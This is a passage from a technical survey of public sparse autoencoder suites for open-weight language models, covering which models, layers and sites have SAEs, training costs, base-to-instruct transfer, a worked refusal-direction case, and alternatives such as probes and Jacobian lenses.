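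SAELens has a registry page for each model, but a page can list many SAEs with little variety among them. In May 2026, Decode Research's *qwen3.5-27b* listed 128 SAEs, half as many as Llama Scope contains. All 128 come from Qwen-Scope, have 81,920 latents and are trained on the residual stream, so the page has none for attention outputs. They differ only in layer and in whether L0 is 50 or 100.

### Models with 70 billion parameters or more

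In April 2025, Goodfire released SAEs for layer 37 of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, and put the weights on Hugging Face. Two 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama also have public SAEs. For one of them, the instruct model Llama-3.3-70B, Goodfire released an SAE for layer 50, together with one for layer 19 of the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers and Llama-3.1-8B has 32, and each SAE covers only one layer.

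Delisle and Tan published SAEs for the middle layer of Llama-3.1-70B as part of their 2026 study of massive activations. Their standard setup used 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text and trained for 20,000 steps of 4,096 activations each, which is about 16 passes through the text. Gemma Scope's narrowest SAEs, by comparison, were trained on 4 billion tokens. Delisle and Tan built their SAEs to compare training runs, and SAEs trained on so little text probably miss many rarer concepts.

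Researchers who need every layer have to use smaller models. The largest options are Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-Scope's two mixture-of-experts models, which have 30 and 35 billion parameters. Neuronpedia also hosts a release by Bartosz Cywinski for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.

The strongest open-weight models are much larger. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* placed Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, at the top of one index of open-weight models. Its weights came out only in November, so it would be surprising if it already had an SAE suite. But Neuronpedia's October list has no earlier Kimi models either, although Moonshot has been releasing weights since at least Kimi K2 in July 2025. K2 has about a trillion parameters, roughly one and a half times as many as DeepSeek-R1.

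There is no sign of a documented SAE suite for Kimi that researchers could use as they use Gemma Scope, though someone may have uploaded a Kimi SAE without listing it prominently.

### Gemma 4

The SAEs for Gemma 4 come from outside Google. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page still listed the Gemma 3 suite as its newest.

*Gemma 4 SAEs* (Chanin, 2026) provides a Matryoshka SAE for one layer of the 31B model. Neuronpedia's *Gemma-4-E2B* (2026) lists another by Chanin for E2B, the smallest Gemma 4 model on the site, and Neuronpedia also has one for E4B, the next size up. Three releases on Hugging Face aim to cover every layer of a model: *gemma-loupe* and *Gemma-4-E2B SAE Atlas* for E2B, and a third for the 31B model, which Kruger describes in *60 Layers of Interpretability*.

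| Model | Release | Layers | Latents per layer | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B base | *gemma-loupe* | All 35 | 49,152 | TopK, L0 of 100 |
| E2B instruct | *Gemma-4-E2B SAE Atlas* | Added as training finishes | 49,152 | JumpReLU |
| E2B | Neuronpedia | 17 | 65K | Matryoshka |
| E4B | Neuronpedia | 21 | 65K | Matryoshka |
| 31B | Chanin | 30 | 131K | Matryoshka |
| 31B | Kruger | All 60 | 43,008 | TopK, L0 of 64 |

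Even with weights for every layer, users may not know what the latents respond to. Kruger's release includes machine-written labels for 50 latents per layer, or 3,000 of about 2.6 million. Claude and GPT-4o labelled them independently, so users can check whether the two descriptions agree. *gemma-loupe* supplies the texts that activate each latent most strongly but leaves users to interpret them. Chanin's SAE for the 31B model has pages on Neuronpedia, but at least one, for latent 131040, has no description.

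Neuronpedia also displays the wrong name for E4B, "Gemma-4-E2B". The identifier in the page's address, `gemma-4-e4b`, is more reliable.

The Hugging Face user joggyback asked in *SAE for this model?* whether a sparse autoencoder existed for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4. Neuronpedia's October list has no entry for that size.

### Instruct, reasoning and multimodal models

The early suites mostly cover base models, although people mainly use instruct models. Llama Scope has no SAEs trained on an instruct model, and only one of Qwen-Scope's seven models is an instruct model. In Gemma Scope 2, by contrast, every SAE for a base model has a counterpart fine-tuned for the instruct model, according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. Because each pair shares a starting point, researchers can follow a latent from one model to the other more easily than with separately trained SAEs.

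The Qwen3 suites would not provide such pairs. Qwen-Scope covers the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, and the Qwen3-Instruct SAEs cover the instruct version, but the two suites differ in design, width, sparsity and training text. Any of these differences could explain why a latent appears in one SAE and not in the other.

An SAE for an instruct model may also have been trained on few conversations. He, Wang and colleagues trained theirs on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and still found useful latents for refusals. In one test, adding one latent's direction to Qwen3-4B's activations raised the model's refusal rate from 68.5% to 95% on harmful prompts and from 3.2% to 51.6% on harmless ones, so the latent was not specific to refusing harmful requests.

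Only some reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, have public SAEs. Neuronpedia hosts Llama Scope R1, a set of SAEs for a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its R1 model, and Andy Arditi's SAEs for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. dams2005 provides SAEs for selected layers of OLMo-3-7B-Think. DeepSeek-R1, which is much larger than these three models, has SAEs for only one layer.

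*MMDiff* has SAEs for two multimodal models, which take images as well as text. They cover all 26 layers of the language model inside PaliGemma 2 3B and all 32 in LLaVA-MORE 8B. The training left out image-token positions because the project compares each multimodal model with a text-only one. The SAEs can therefore help show how multimodal training changed the way the models process text, but they are a poor choice for studying how the models represent images.

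### Mixture-of-experts models

Many of the largest open-weight models are mixture-of-experts models. Qwen-Scope covers two models of this type, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, where "A3B" means that about 3 billion parameters are active for each token. gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-R1 also use this architecture.

The size of an SAE depends on the length of the activation vector, which can be short even in a large model. Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-1.7B both have residual stream vectors of 2,048 numbers, so a 32K SAE has the same number of weights for either model. However, collecting activations for the Qwen3-30B-A3B SAE requires running the larger model.

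Qwen-Scope's SAEs for mixture-of-experts models read the residual stream after the model has combined the outputs of the selected experts. Researchers can use them to find what information is present after a layer, but not which expert supplied it. To identify the expert, they would need SAEs or transcoders for the individual experts, which none of the main suites includes.

For each of these models, the 32K SAEs are available only with an L0 of 50 and the 128K SAEs only with an L0 of 100. If the wider SAE does better on a test, a researcher can't tell whether the extra width or the extra active latents made the difference.

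### Sites beyond the residual stream

Most SAEs outside the main suites read only the residual stream. Because the stream is a sum of all earlier outputs, an SAE there does not show which attention layer or MLP added a feature. Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and Gemma Scope 2 are still the main resources for finding that out. In the first Gemma Scope, only the 2B model has transcoders.

The same label can also refer to different vectors in different suites. Lieberum and colleagues trained their attention SAEs on the concatenated outputs of the attention heads, before the final matrix mixes them. He, Wang and colleagues trained theirs on the output of that matrix. Before the mixing, each number belongs to a particular head, so researchers can calculate how much each head contributes to a latent. They can't do this from the mixed activation alone.

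Whether a site has public SAEs is a poor guide to how well they work there, and the available comparisons between sites conflict. Lieberum and colleagues found that inserting a residual stream SAE raised the model's loss more than inserting an attention or MLP SAE. He, Wang and colleagues reported that attention SAEs recovered less of Qwen3-1.7B's performance than residual stream or MLP SAEs did.

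The conflict may come from the use of different measures. Lieberum and colleagues used the raw increase in loss, while He, Wang and colleagues describe their measure as the extent of recovery. If that measure uses a zero-ablation baseline, as the loss recovered metric does, the same small increase would look much worse for an attention layer.

### Undisclosed training text

Google and Alibaba have not published the text they used to train Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope. Lieberum and colleagues say only that most of the Gemma Scope text came from the same distribution as the pretraining text for the first Gemma models. A missing latent is harder to interpret when outsiders can't search the training text. If a Gemma Scope SAE has no latent for a rare disease, the model may not represent the disease as a separate feature, or the SAE's training text may have mentioned the disease too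 rarely.

Llama Scope avoids this problem by using SlimPajama, a public collection of web pages, code, books and scientific papers, in its original proportions. SlimPajama may differ from the text Llama 3.1 was trained on, but nobody outside Meta can measure how closely they match because Meta has not published the training data.

### SAEs for closed models

Companies have also trained SAEs on models whose weights are secret. *Llama Scope* includes two such projects from 2024 in its comparison. Anthropic trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. OpenAI trained SAEs with up to 16 million latents on a layer about five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. The widest SAEs in the public suites have about 1 million latents.

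Both companies published papers with examples of what the latents respond to. OpenAI also released its training code, a viewer for some of GPT-4's latents, and its SAEs for GPT-2 Small. Neither company released the SAE weights for its closed model. Those weights would be of limited use because outsiders can't access the activations that the encoder needs. Outsiders can read the published examples, but they can't test a latent on new text or check what happens when they change it.

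### How long SAEs take to appear

The delay between a model and its first large SAE suite has ranged from about a month to a year.

| Models | Model release | Suite | Suite release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B and 27B | June 2024 | Gemma Scope | July 2024 | About 1 month |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | Llama Scope | October 2024 | 3 months |
| Gemma 3, 1B to 27B | March 2025 | Gemma Scope 2 | December 2025 | 9 months |
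| Qwen3 | April 2025 | Qwen-Scope | May 2026 | About 1 year |

A company can start training SAEs before it releases the model, while everyone else has to wait for the weights. Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope on 31 July 2024, the same day that Google released Gemma-2-2B (Google DeepMind, 2024). But it didn't announce its suite for Gemma 3 until 19 December 2025, nine months after the first Gemma 3 models came out (Google DeepMind, 2025).

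The size of the second suite may explain part of the delay, since it covers every layer of ten models, while the first covered every layer of only two. The team had also lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research by then. The technical paper for Gemma Scope 2 is dated 16 September 2025, so some of the delay may have come after much of the technical work was complete.

SAEs for a single layer can come out sooner than a full suite. Google released Gemma 4 in spring 2026, and Neuronpedia lists May as the date of the release that includes the E4B SAE. Outside developers could therefore use that SAE while there was still no official suite.

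Descriptions of the latents may be published later than the weights. In early 2026, Neuronpedia was still uploading pages and machine-written descriptions for Gemma Scope 2, which has more than 64 million latents on the site, and expected to finish by 14 February. Researchers who wanted to search for a concept by name therefore had to wait about two months after the weights were released.

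## Experiments that missing coverage rules out, and ways around it

The supply of pretrained SAEs affects which models researchers study. Most of the evidence on SAE quality comes from a few models, and Gemma-2-2B appears in every major study in the table below.

| Study | Layers of Gemma-2-2B | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| SAEBench, its own SAEs | 12 | Pythia-160M, layer 8 |
| SAEBench, Gemma Scope SAEs | 5, 12, 19 | Gemma-2-9B, layers 9, 20, 31 |
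| Korznikov's frozen baselines | 12, 19 | Llama-3-8B, layer 16 |
| Chanin's audit, repeated scoring | 12 | GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B |
| Chanin's audit, training runs | 12 | None |
| AxBench (instruct versions) | 10, 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layers 20, 31 |
| Kantamneni's probing study | 12, for comparing designs | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20; Llama-3.1-8B |

Layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B is popular partly because Google released SAEs of more widths for it than for the model's other layers. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at every doubling of width from 16,000 to 524,000 latents only for that layer and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. SAEs with a million latents exist only for layers 5, 12 and 19 of the smaller model and layers 9, 20 and 31 of the larger one. SAEBench used these layers to study widths up to a million latents.

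AxBench tests instruct models, but Gemma Scope has no SAEs trained on the instruct version of Gemma-2-2B, so Wu and colleagues had to use SAEs trained on the base model instead.

Researchers sometimes cite the availability of SAEs as a reason for choosing a model. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024) suggests repeating its tests on Gemma-2-9B because that model has public SAEs in several widths. A student project on fine-tuned models chose Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B partly because SAELens already had SAEs for them, and the students had no time to train their own.

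Habit also limits which layers get studied. Korznikov and colleagues trained all their own SAEs and could have picked any layer, but they chose layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B to follow the Matryoshka paper by Bussmann and colleagues. Using the same layer makes results easier to compare, though nobody knows how many of the findings are specific to that layer. In SAEBench, the ranking of designs changed on Pythia-160M, and the effect of width on some scores depended on the layer.

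### What researchers can't study without the right SAE

Some behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests or working through a long chain of thought, barely exists in base models. DeepSeek-R1 has a public SAE for only one layer, so researchers can look for latents linked to its reasoning there but can't follow them across layers.

Comparing a concept across model families is also difficult, because the public SAE suites differ in much besides the model. A fair comparison needs matching SAEs, and Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained their own for *Feature Drift*. They trained 18 SAEs, one at each of three depths in six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. All 18 had the same design, width (65,536), L0 (100) and training text (2 billion tokens per SAE). They also trained SAEs on the instruct versions of the models.

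Tracing a computation requires SAEs for several sites at every layer. With residual stream SAEs alone, a researcher might see that a latent for "Paris" is off after layer 14 and on after layer 15, but couldn't tell whether attention copied the information from an earlier token or the MLP recalled it. Lieberum and colleagues covered every layer and site of two models mainly to make this kind of analysis possible. But a full set takes up a lot of memory. For Gemma-2-2B, three sites at each of 26 layers make 78 SAEs, or roughly 23 GB at the narrowest width. Storing them at 16-bit precision halves this, and Lieberum and colleagues found that it made a negligible difference to the SAEs' performance.

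Studies of width or sparsity require SAEs that differ in only that respect. Few layers have them. Even in the Gemma Scope series at layer 12, the widest SAEs, with a million latents, were trained with a different range of sparsity penalties, so they aren't strictly comparable with the narrower ones.

Finally, a covered model may be too weak for the task. SAEBench's unlearning test covers only biology for this reason. As an example of a more capable model, Google DeepMind cites C2S Scale, which has 27 billion parameters and helped discover a potential cancer therapy pathway. Gemma Scope 2 includes SAEs for a model of the same size, but not for C2S Scale.

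Even if a model has SAEs, they may work poorly on the text a researcher wants to study. Lieberum and colleagues inserted Gemma Scope SAEs into the Gemma models and measured the rise in loss on several kinds of text. The SAEs did best on mathematics problems and worst on Europarl, which contains European Parliament proceedings in many languages. The researchers suspect this is because the training text was mostly English. Someone studying how Gemma represents Finnish therefore has an SAE for every layer, but those SAEs may not work well on Finnish.

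### Using a base model's SAE on its instruct version

The easiest workaround for an instruct model with no pretrained SAE is to use one trained on its base model. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested this on a middle layer of Mistral-7B in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*. Judged by loss alone, the base SAE worked nearly as well on the instruct model as an SAE trained on that model, raising the loss by 0.10 compared with 0.08.

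The difference was larger on other measures. The base SAE explained 61% of the variance in the instruct model's activations and the instruct SAE explained 69%, even though the base SAE used more latents (an L0 of 126 against 101). The base SAE also failed on the largest activations, mostly at special tokens and line breaks. These made up less than 1% of the total, and the researchers excluded them from the figures above.

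Lieberum and colleagues found a similar pattern in Gemma-2-9B. They had the instruct model answer 1,024 prompts and reconstructed its activations with base SAEs and with instruct SAEs. The base SAEs raised the loss almost as little as the instruct SAEs did, but the difference in unexplained variance was larger. They suggest that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses its existing features, and also adds some chat-specific features that have little effect on predicting the next token. An SAE could miss those added features, which may be the ones a researcher wants to study, without much effect on the loss.

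Galichin and colleagues measured the effects of the text and the model separately. Switching from ordinary text to conversations increased a base SAE's unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching from the base model to the instruct model on those conversations added another 2–3%. The base SAEs were about 9% worse than SAEs trained directly on the instruct models and conversations. That probably understates the benefit of dedicated SAEs, since these were trained on only a quarter as much text. The Qwen2.5 models showed little deterioration, perhaps because their base versions had already been trained on many conversations.

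Transfer can also fail completely. For the first-generation Gemma 2B, Kissane and colleagues found that SAEs did not transfer between the base and instruct models, whose weights differed more than usual. In the student project, transfer to models fine-tuned for specialised tasks sometimes worked and sometimes failed. A base SAE explained 68% of the variance in Mistral-7B and 58% after the model was fine-tuned on mathematics. On a Gemma-2B model fine-tuned for Python, another base SAE did far worse than predicting the mean activation.

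Users should therefore measure explained variance and L0 on the fine-tuned model before relying on an SAE trained on the base model. Even with good results, the SAE may lack latents for the behaviour of interest, as it did for refusal.

### A worked case: refusal in Qwen3-8B

Suppose a researcher wants to know what makes the instruct version of Qwen3-8B refuse a request. Qwen-Scope has SAEs for every layer, but only for the base model's residual stream. The Qwen3-Instruct suite covers the instruct model, but only layers 0 to 8. He et al., who trained that suite, steered refusal at layer 18 in Qwen3-1.7B and layer 19 in Qwen3-4B, so the first nine layers of the 8B model are probably too early.

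The researcher could still do the following:

1. Collect the instruct model's activations just before it answers, for a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. The difference-in-means direction between the two sets is the refusal direction, and finding it takes no SAE.
2. Run the base SAE on the same activations and rank its latents by how much more they fire on the harmful requests.
3. Take the top k latents and find the combination of their decoder directions that comes closest to the refusal direction.
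4. Add or remove this combination in the instruct model and see whether its refusals change.

Galichin and colleagues did this on Gemma-2-2B with a base SAE they had trained on web text and other ordinary documents. The table gives the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and its reconstruction. For comparison, they selected latents using the base model's activations on the same requests.

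| Latents used | Chosen on the instruct model | Chosen on the base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

With a cosine of 0.51, the 64 latents account for only about 26% (0.51²) of the direction's squared length. Yet adding this partial reconstruction made the instruct model refuse about half of a set of harmless requests, and removing it affected refusals about as much as removing the true direction. The 64 latents chosen on the base model had much weaker effects, and only five of them were also in the other set.

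The experiment shows that latents learned from a base model can influence refusal in the instruct model. Galichin and colleagues also argue that fine-tuning mostly repurposes existing features instead of creating new ones, which they call feature drift. As further evidence, they looked at tokens where the two models' activations differed substantially. The base SAE reconstructed the instruct model's activations with 30–70% of the error from substituting the base model's activations. The latents that fired were also quite different in the two models.

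The evidence for repurposing is reasonable, but a base SAE is a poor tool for ruling out new features. Its dictionary is fixed, so a new feature can only show up as reconstruction error or as a mixture of old latents. Here, the dictionary leaves 74% of the refusal direction's squared length unexplained, and some of that could be a feature the base model never had. Galichin and colleagues cite studies that trained dictionaries on both models and found concepts specific to the fine-tuned one.

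A poor reconstruction could also come from the SAE's training text. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a follow-up to the work by Kissane and colleagues, tested this on the chat version of Qwen1.5-0.5B. The researchers trained two SAEs on the same layer, each with 32,768 latents and 400 million training tokens. One was trained on the Pile, a general text collection, and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. They put the Pile documents into the model's chat format so that both training sets contained the usual markers.

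The conversation-trained SAE represented the refusal direction much better than the Pile SAE, which needed more than 32 latents to reconstruct it as accurately as the other did with one. The conversation-trained SAE's most relevant latents were also easier to understand. Its top latent fired at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal, while one of the Pile SAE's top three fired on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The likely reason is that harmful requests are rare in general text, so giving them their own latent would do little to reduce the training loss of an SAE with limited width.

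The choice of text mattered more than the choice of model. Training an SAE on the base model with conversations gave a better reconstruction of the refusal direction than training one on the chat model with the Pile. This evidence comes from one tiny model with one SAE per condition, but it is consistent with what Galichin and colleagues found about the separate effects of text and model.

This result also casts doubt on Gemma Scope's instruct SAEs, because Lieberum and colleagues trained them on ordinary documents placed in Gemma's chat format, as the follow-up study did with its weaker SAE. An SAE labeled "instruct" therefore hasn't necessarily learned much from conversations.

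For Qwen3-8B, the researcher could use Qwen-Scope to find latents that help produce refusals. If they found no clear refusal latent, they could conclude little about the model. The SAEs also can't show which attention layer or MLP produces the refusal direction. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* uses Gemma Scope to investigate how the instruct version of Gemma-2-2B generates this direction. Gemma Scope includes SAEs for the attention and MLP outputs, but all of its SAEs for the 2B model were trained on the base version.

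### What it costs to train an SAE

Training a new SAE is often practical for a question about one layer. The table starts from the 12 hours that Korznikov and colleagues needed for 500 million tokens on one A100 graphics card. It then estimates the time for larger projects on Gemma-2-2B, assuming that time grows in proportion to the number of SAEs and tokens.

| Project | SAEs | Tokens for each | A100-hours |
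|---|---|---|---|
| One site at one layer | 1 | 500 million | 12 |
| Residual stream, every layer | 26 | 500 million | 312 |
| Three sites, every layer | 78 | 500 million | 936 |
| Residual stream, every layer, five levels of L0 | 130 | 500 million | 1,560 |
| Residual stream, every layer, longer training | 26 | 8 billion | 4,992 |

The last row uses as much text as Lieberum and colleagues did for Gemma Scope SAEs of about the same width. That run would take a single card about seven months.

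These figures are rough. Narrower SAEs that share activations cost much less, and Karvonen estimated about $1 for six SAEs with 16,000 latents. Results from Ghosh and colleagues suggest that a run of 50 million tokens might be enough to test a training method, but that studying individual latents requires a longer one.

Training a full suite of sparse autoencoders is beyond most research groups. Gemma Scope used more than 20% as much computing power as training GPT-3, and its developers saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk (a pebibyte is about 1.1 million gigabytes). For Gemma-2-9B, activations for 8 billion tokens from a single site and layer took up about 100 tebibytes (110,000 gigabytes). The developers estimate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is at least ten times cheaper than recomputing them.

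Training an SAE can be fairly quick with enough hardware. Lieberum and colleagues used eight of Google's TPU v3 chips to train an SAE with 131,000 latents, and each batch of 4,096 activations took 45 milliseconds. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about 24 hours, not counting the time to produce the activations. Gemma Scope took a lot of compute largely because it has so many SAEs.

Even groups at large companies may have to leave gaps. He and colleagues at Alibaba trained their Qwen3 suite on 14 data-centre graphics cards, using 5 to 9 billion tokens depending on the model. The suite lacks some layers of Qwen3-8B, which they plan to add later.

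### Starting from an existing SAE

Researchers can reduce the amount of training needed by fine-tuning an existing SAE instead of training one from scratch. Kissane and colleagues continued training their Mistral-7B base SAE on 5 million activations from the instruct model. The fine-tuned SAE was sparser than one trained from scratch on 800 million tokens, and about as accurate. It also handled the very large activations that the base SAE had got wrong.

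The fine-tuning used the Pile, so it does not show that 5 million tokens can add latents for chat behaviour. The study also did not check whether the latents stayed interpretable. Fine-tuning on conversations instead was only a partial solution in Smith and colleagues' study of harmful requests.

An SAE from a smaller model can also be a starting point for training one on a larger model. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, learned an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) between the residual streams of two language models and used it to convert the smaller model's SAE weights for use in the larger one. Training from these weights could take half as much compute as starting from scratch. This could help with a large model whose smaller relative already has SAEs, but it saves less if running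 the large model to collect activations takes most of the compute.

### One SAE for several layers

Neighbouring layers often have similar residual streams, so they may not each need an SAE. Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *Group-SAE*, measured the angles between activations at different layers and grouped the layers whose activations pointed in similar directions. They then trained one SAE per group, drawing each training activation from a randomly chosen layer in that group.

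If A is the cost of computing the activations, T is the cost of training one SAE, L is the number of layers and G is the number of groups, then:

```
cost with one SAE per layer = A + L × T
cost with one SAE per group = A + G × T
```

Suppose a model has 26 layers in 13 groups, and computing the activations takes as much compute as training four SAEs. If T is the compute needed to train one SAE, training one per group instead of one per layer reduces the total from 30T to 17T, or by 43%. The reduction is less than half because researchers still have to run the language model.

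Ghilardi and colleagues tested the method on Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, and cut training compute by up to 50%. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with one full-sized SAE per layer, while automated interpretability scores were similar or slightly better.

Another way to save the same amount is to train a smaller SAE for every layer. On Pythia-1B, those smaller SAEs left 18.8% of the variance unexplained and raised the model's loss by 8.1%, compared with 18.2% and 6.4% for the grouped SAEs. Choosing groups by angle didn't always give better results, though. On Pythia-160M, evenly spaced groups raised the loss by 5.4%, compared with 6.0% for groups based on angles.

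A shared SAE also lets researchers follow a latent from layer to layer, because the latent keeps the same index across the layers in its group. But the method covers only the residual stream, and the final layer was different enough to need its own SAE. The tests used three small models, so it is unclear how many layers could share an SAE in a larger model such as Qwen3.5-27B.

### Working without an SAE

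Many questions don't require an SAE. Researchers can train a probe or compute a difference-in-means direction on any model whose activations they can read, as in the first step of the refusal study. These methods also did better than SAEs in most of the comparisons on detecting known concepts. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* reports more mixed results on whether Gemma 2 models recognise that a question is answerable. Residual-stream probes beat SAE latents on the kind of data they were trained on, but results on other kinds of data varied sharply.

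Researchers who want to explore a model without a known concept to probe for can examine its neurons. The Neuron Lens database (2026) covers neurons in Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3-8B. Gemma 4 12B had no entry in Neuronpedia's October list, so examining neurons may be the most practical way to explore it. The database isn't a direct replacement for a residual stream SAE, though, because neurons belong to the MLPs.

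Another option is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives, and here it describes how small changes to the activations at one layer affect a later layer. Fitting a lens takes very little text, and *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* offers lenses fitted on only 25 prompts per model. They cover DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with about 280 billion parameters, and Qwen3.6-27B, neither of which has an SAE on Neuronpedia. *jspace lenses* covers five models, including Gemma 4 12B.

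A J-lens can help a researcher see how an activation is likely to affect the model's later processing. It doesn't split the activation into a short list of reusable units, so studying feature splitting, width or sparsity still requires someone to train the SAEs.
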